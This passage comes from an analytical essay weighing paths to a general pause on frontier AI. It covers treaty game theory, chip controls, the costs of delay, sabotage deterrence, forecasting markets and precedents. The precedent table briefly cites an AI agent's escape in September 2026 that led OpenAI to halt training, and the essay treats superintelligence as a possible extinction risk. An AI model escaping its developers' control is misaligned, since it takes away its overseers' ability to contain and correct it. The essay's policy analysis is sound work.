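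He also disputes the idea that countries are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, you have a good reason to race as well. But suppose the rival is going slowly, and the risk falls to 10% if you do the same. Racing would then raise your own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

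Whether that is worth it depends on how much your country wants to win. If extinction has a value of 0 and a world your country leads has a value of 1, racing against a slow rival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Going slowly is worth 0.9 × *s*, where *s* is the value of a world shared with the rival. Going slowly is better if *s* is greater than about 0.56, so a government would race only if it thought a shared world was at most about 56% as good as one it led.

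Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Either outcome is stable, so which one occurs depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. A government that says publicly that its rival will never cooperate may make cooperation less likely.

The argument fails if one of the leaders doesn't believe in the danger. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a leader who thinks the risk is 1% no matter who builds superintelligence has little to gain from slowing down together. This seems to describe the Trump administration, whose officials talk mostly about beating China, so evidence about the danger could do more to bring about a treaty than improving the treaty's design would.

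Carlsmith's support for building the ability to stop is firmer than his support for any particular halt. He worries that an international regime could concentrate power, that democracies could unwisely cede an advantage to authoritarian states, and that a badly designed pause could cause a backlash. He also rejects the view that people concerned about safety should give up technical research and campaign for a halt instead. A halt that prevented researchers from studying capable models could waste the time it was meant to provide.

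### Better algorithms and unused hardware

Better algorithms could defeat a long halt even if nobody built a secret data centre. If the compute required for a given model kept falling threefold each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two after ten years. If the improvement slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would still take about 1,700 chips, which inspectors would be much more likely to find.

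The hardwired pause therefore lasts ten years only if algorithmic progress slows sharply, which it might because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. According to the proposal, the pause's length depends on this. But existing models running on inference-only chips could still help researchers look for better training methods, so some limits on research like those in MIRI's draft may be unavoidable.

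Critics also fear a sudden jump when the halt ends. If companies had spent years collecting chips they were not allowed to train on, they could use them all at once. The AI Futures Project itself warns about this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose compute keeps growing while it waits, and finds that whether a pause followed by a rapid catch-up lowers the danger depends on when the pause takes place.

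The model adds up the danger from each month of the period when AI is taking over AI research. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the total because people keep using the existing AI system. It removes 0.20 afterwards because the developer then has more compute and spends less time at the later, more dangerous stages. Together, these changes would raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 59%. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total danger, because the system in use during the pause is already dangerous. The calculation assumes that the danger of training stronger systems rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises faster than that, catching up quickly could add danger even after an early pause.

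Removing the hardware is the most direct answer to this objection. MIRI estimates that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI decided against this option because people would lose the use of existing AI. The hardwired pause is a compromise, since companies would have plenty of chips when it ended but few that could train a model.

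### Less careful developers and concentrated power

MIRI's authors accept that a partial halt would let less careful developers catch up. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China deal without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They would therefore deny chips to every country outside the treaty.

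Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that such enforcement would work. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have since acquired the bomb. The article argues that most American allies stayed non-nuclear because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that the treaty did not deter Pakistan or North Korea.

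The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good objection to the view that signatures are enough. MIRI argues that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, but concedes that a similar record wouldn't be good enough for AI, because it believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Enforcing an AI treaty might be easier, because a country can mine its own uranium but can't yet make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. That advantage will last only as long as the chip supply chain stays concentrated.

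The power to enforce a halt is also dangerous. Governments would know where every large group of chips was, inspect how the chips were used and monitor researchers. The draft argues that without a halt, control over superintelligence might end up with between one and ten people, which would be worse. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and controllable enough to give anyone power. People who think it is decades away would see little benefit in accepting the surveillance.

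The companies whose models were allowed to continue could also profit from a pause, since they could raise prices without new competitors. The hardwired proposal acknowledges that regulators would have to prevent this.

### The cost of waiting and how a halt would end

A halt would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most serious version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die without a great medical advance. When he counts only the interests of existing people, even a high risk of catastrophe often seems worth taking. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best course is to develop AI quickly and pause briefly just before full deployment.

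About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in the deaths of roughly 7.5% of people now alive. To save more of them than that, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. MIRI researchers say that many experts put that risk at around 10%, so by this narrow measure the halt would be only just worthwhile, and only if it removed most of the risk.

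The answer depends on the assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the halt would need to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If future generations count as well, extinction is so much worse than delay that a long halt is easy to justify. Ordinary medical progress would also continue, since all the proposals allow narrow AI for medicine. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits without the danger.

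If the halt never ended, the benefits of advanced AI would be lost for good. MIRI's draft suggests lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. Researchers could argue for decades about whether those conditions had been met. Changes to the treaty also require both American and Chinese consent, so either government could keep the halt going for its own reasons, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow.

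The draft puts more weight on the risk that a halt would end too soon, through a secret project or a loss of political will. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 lasted less than three years, which supports this concern, although restrictions built into laws and institutions tend to last longer than informal promises. A fixed end date, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but every country would also know when to be ready to race.

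### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

Without an agreement, a government that feared a rival would build superintelligence might try to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each country holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

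MIRI sees two main problems with relying on this. A government would have to know how advanced its rival's AI was and act before it became dangerous, but even developers are often surprised by what their models can do. An attack could also start a war. Nobody has defined how much progress in AI would justify bombing a data centre, whereas nuclear deterrence has an obvious line because everyone can tell when a missile has been launched.

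An attack might not stop the work for long. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put many more people and much more money into a secret weapons programme. A government whose AI project was damaged could similarly move the work somewhere harder to find, with more reason than before to finish it.

The threat of force would remain under a treaty. MIRI's draft would gather chips into known sites, partly so that members could disable them more easily if a country broke the rules, and Carlsmith mentions that countries could deliberately build data centres that are vulnerable to attack. Inspections would make this threat less dangerous, because a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack out of mistaken fear.

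## How likely each path is

People have published forecasts of a crash in AI shares, a US–China treaty and government limits on AI, but hardly any of a general pause. Most of these forecasts come from small groups on public forecasting websites. A rough estimate is still possible from the separate conditions a pause would have to meet, but it depends heavily on guesses.

### When advanced AI might arrive

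A pause has to come before superintelligence, so every path has a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. Volunteers on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, expect advanced AI soon. In late October 2026, their median forecast for when "the first weakly general AI system" would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" was September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for "the first general AI system", which must also have physical skills such as assembling a model car, was November 2030, based on about 1,900.

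On a third question, 357 forecasters expected superintelligence to follow the weaker system after 28 months, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives roughly January 2030. The date is approximate because the forecasters were not all the same people and middle forecasts don't add up exactly. The forecasts have also changed quickly. On June 20, the Metaculus forecasts were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. Four months later, they were earlier by about ten months and more than two years, respectively.

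The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good forecasting record), who give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as skilled people. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier.

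The panel's definition is more demanding than Metaculus's, which explains some of the gap. But the panel also seems to underestimate how fast AI improves. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task any AI could complete with 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours long, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

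*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters and finds none of them especially reliable. It is therefore defensible to expect AGI anywhere between 2030 and 2050, and a treaty or a crash is much more likely to come in time if AGI arrives late in that range.

### Why an 80% chance of AGI does not leave 20% for a pause

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The other 20% is the chance that no such majority agrees by then, which could happen even if nothing stops AI development.

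To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that cost ten times as much as a person would not count, however capable, nor would one that a government kept for itself. The 20% also includes futures in which AGI is too hard to build this century or the panel can't agree that it has arrived.

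The survey's 80% chance of AGI this century includes futures with a pause. If every developer stopped in 2030 for ten years, they would still have sixty years to build AGI before 2100. A forecaster could give a 60% chance to such a pause and an 80% chance to AGI this century without contradiction. We therefore can't use the survey to set a minimum or maximum on the chance of a pause.

### Forecasts of a crash

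In March 2026, the 59 traders in Manifold's play-money market *AI bubble pops in 2026?* put the chance at 25%. The market resolves to yes if the seven biggest American technology shares fall 20% from their peak over three months, or if the Nasdaq-100 falls 15% and the financial press blames an AI bubble. A similar real-money contract on Polymarket, "AI bubble burst in 2026?", was at 22% in late July, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Its trading volume was only $2,500 and the price had jumped more than five points in a day, so a single trader could have moved it.

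Two forecasters also made a private bet, described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. One staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 and would win $25,000 if it happened, which implies a chance of about 17%. The bet counts as a crash any two of three outcomes: OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies' revenues are already far above these limits, so the forecaster who bet on a crash will almost certainly lose.

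All three forecasts are about share prices or revenue in a single year. Technology shares could fall by 20% without any developer cancelling a training run, so the chance of a halt must be well below 25%. There is no good published forecast of a funding collapse deep enough to stop frontier development.

### Forecasts of a pause or a treaty

The best-known question about companies was Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). For a yes, one of the three had to announce a pause on "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026. In June 2025, 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance. None of the companies announced such a pause in time, but less than nine months after the deadline OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models. That might not have counted, since the pause may not have covered pretraining,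 but it was close enough to make the 2.5% look like a poor guide to the following year.

The prediction market closest to a general pause is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* by the end of 2033, which stood at 23% in March 2026. A moratorium counts only if it is binding and enforced, for example through chip controls or inspections. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller group of major powers must adopt it and threaten the countries that refuse. Only nine people had traded, so the figure is very weak evidence.

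More traders, 51, had bet on Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat, will humans deliberately cause*, which asks whether people will bring on an AI winter by the end of 2029. In October 2025 it stood at 18%. The answer is yes only if majorities in polls from three rich countries see AI as a threat to humanity and people then deliberately cause a winter. The 18% is therefore the chance of both happening, not, as the title suggests, the chance of a winter if people come to fear AI. A significant slowdown would be enough for a yes, so the chance of a full stop is probably lower.

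More people have made forecasts about a treaty. In early June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A day later, 110 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign an AGI-limiting treaty before 2030. The second figure is lower despite the extra year, perhaps because a signed treaty is harder to get than an agreement.

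A much looser condition is that the US and China both join "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". They could meet it by reporting their training runs to each other, without stopping any. In July 2025, the forecasts for Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) were a 19% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. On another copy of the question from that year, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 22 forecasters gave a 16% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

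All these treaty forecasts predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the autumn summits. Those events probably raised the odds a little, but neither government has proposed a limit on training, so a 5–10% chance of a treaty with such a limit by 2030 still seems reasonable. Foreign-policy specialists are also pessimistic about regulation. Almost all of the 350 surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*).

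### Forecasts of a government order

Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) stood at 41.9% in December 2024, with 101 forecasters, and at 39.9% in June 2026, with 106. The forecast hardly changed during a year and a half of rapid AI progress. Such restrictions could be too loose to affect current training, and 2050 may be long after superintelligence is developed.

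Metaculus forecasts about compute restrictions are inconsistent, which is a reason to treat such numbers with caution. On a linked question, 52 forecasters gave restrictions a 30% chance if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they don't. Since one of the two must happen, the overall chance should lie between 15% and 30%, but forecasters on the main question put it at about 40%. Either the two groups of forecasters disagree or some of them haven't thought it through. Still, fast progress plausibly makes a government more likely to act.

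The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is the best survey on government action. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed on June 10, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it shows that the government can act suddenly when it already has the legal power.

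Restricting release does not stop training, and nobody seems to have published a good forecast of whether a government will order its own developers to stop training. The near-term chance must be low. In May 2026, 34 traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of the United States adopting even one new binding safety requirement that year at 26%.

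### Building an estimate for the warning-shot path

Without a direct forecast, one can break a path into conditions and multiply their chances. For a warning shot to cause a long general pause, a harmful event has to happen in time, it has to make somebody stop, the stop has to reach every leading developer, and it has to last. Each chance must assume that the earlier conditions have been met:

P(long general pause) = P(event in time) × P(stop, given the event) × P(all developers, given a stop) × P(lasts, given all developers)

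The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050. If one does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

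The other numbers below are illustrative. "Lasts" means continues for at least a year. The last two columns give the final answer when one number changes and the other three stay at their central values.

| Condition | Central | Low | High | Answer with low value | Answer with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful event happens in time | 31% | 16% | 62% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| A leading developer or its government stops training | 50% | 25% | 80% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
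| The stop reaches all leading developers | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The stop lasts at least a year | 40% | 20% | 80% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The central estimate is 0.31 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.6%. Coverage matters most because, at 10%, it has the most room to rise and could increase the result up to tenfold. The estimate for coverage is low because no company's pause in 2026 made all its rivals stop. It could be much higher if the United States and China had a halt ready to use before the event happened.

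The answer ranges from 0.04% with all the low guesses to 20% with all the high ones. The central estimate is probably too low, because it treats every event as average. Suppose one event in ten is so terrible that each of the last three conditions has an 80% chance. Those events alone would contribute 0.31 × 0.1 × 0.8³, or 1.6%, which is more than twice the central estimate for all events. Most of the chance of a long pause may therefore come from rare disasters.

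Even a terrible event might not be enough. On Metaculus in 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. But there could be several warning shots. At the central values, each event has a 2% chance of leading to a long general pause (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4), so five independent events would together have an almost 10% chance.

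The chance of an event in time also depends on when superintelligence arrives. It is below 16% if superintelligence arrives around January 2030 and about 62% if it arrives in 2050. But fast progress makes accidents more likely, so the shortest timelines may bring the most warnings. The experts thought a global AI catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, would be about five times as likely by the end of the century with rapid progress by 2030 as with slow progress.

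### How the paths affect one another

The overall chance of a general pause depends on how the paths are related as well as how likely each one is. Suppose a crash, a warning shot and a treaty each had a 10% chance of causing a pause. If each ruled out the others, the chances would add up to 30%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one causing a pause would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If they could only happen together, it would be 10%.

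One path could make another more or less likely. A crash would slow AI down and make it less frightening, so politicians might drop the subject just as a treaty became easier to sign. It would also delay superintelligence, giving everyone more time. An accident could frighten governments into a treaty they would never otherwise sign, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the treaty limiting nuclear tests. But if one country blamed another for the accident, that could ruin the negotiations.

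An accident could also cause a crash in AI investment. New safety rules would raise costs, as they did for nuclear power, and investors might decide that the industry was too risky. A government halt would have a similar effect, since companies that had promised investors ever better models would still have to pay for their compute but couldn't build those models. That would make governments reluctant to order a halt, but if investment did collapse during one, developers would find it harder to restart.

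A pause by one company can make a wider pause less likely. OpenAI stopped a training run on September 20, 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later. If customers move to a rival whenever a company pauses, its managers will hesitate to pause again. But OpenAI also used its pause to argue for common standards, and if governments adopted them, that pause would have made a general one easier.

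### Which kinds of stop have precedents

| Case | Trigger | Who stopped, and what | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Poor results and high costs | US agencies stopped most funding | About 20 years |
| Second AI winter, from 1987 | Expert systems disappointed their buyers | Companies, investors and DARPA cut funding, but other AI research continued | Until the mid-1990s or later |
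| US nuclear construction, from the late 1970s | Weak demand and costly loans, then an accident | Utilities stopped starting new reactors | More than 30 years |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Fear of an accident | Biologists everywhere stopped two kinds of experiment | Seven months |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Alarm about fallout | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests, but France did not join | Almost three years |
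| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | The same three governments stopped all except underground tests | Still in force |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A regulator's order about privacy | OpenAI withdrew one product from one country | About four weeks |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models | Two weeks, and up to 39 days for the largest run |
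| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent's escape | OpenAI stopped RL and some inference with its most capable models | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | No incident | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks |

Agreement is the path with the best precedent for a short pause. The gene-splicing moratorium is the only case in the table in which researchers across a whole field stopped the work that worried them, and it ended when they had a safer way to continue. OpenAI's pauses involved frontier AI, so they are more relevant, but they are evidence only that an accident can make one company pause for a few weeks.

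The best precedent for a long stop is money running out, as it did for American reactors and machine translation. Nobody had to enforce either stop, because few people wanted to pay for the work. The test ban treaty has lasted even longer, but it let weapons development continue.

Italy's decision to give up nuclear power after Chernobyl is some precedent for an accident causing a long stop, but only in one country.

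The precedents for a collapse in funding are also hard to apply to AI, because demand for AI was still strong in late 2026. Demand would have to fall a long way before a thirty-year pause like the nuclear industry's became likely.
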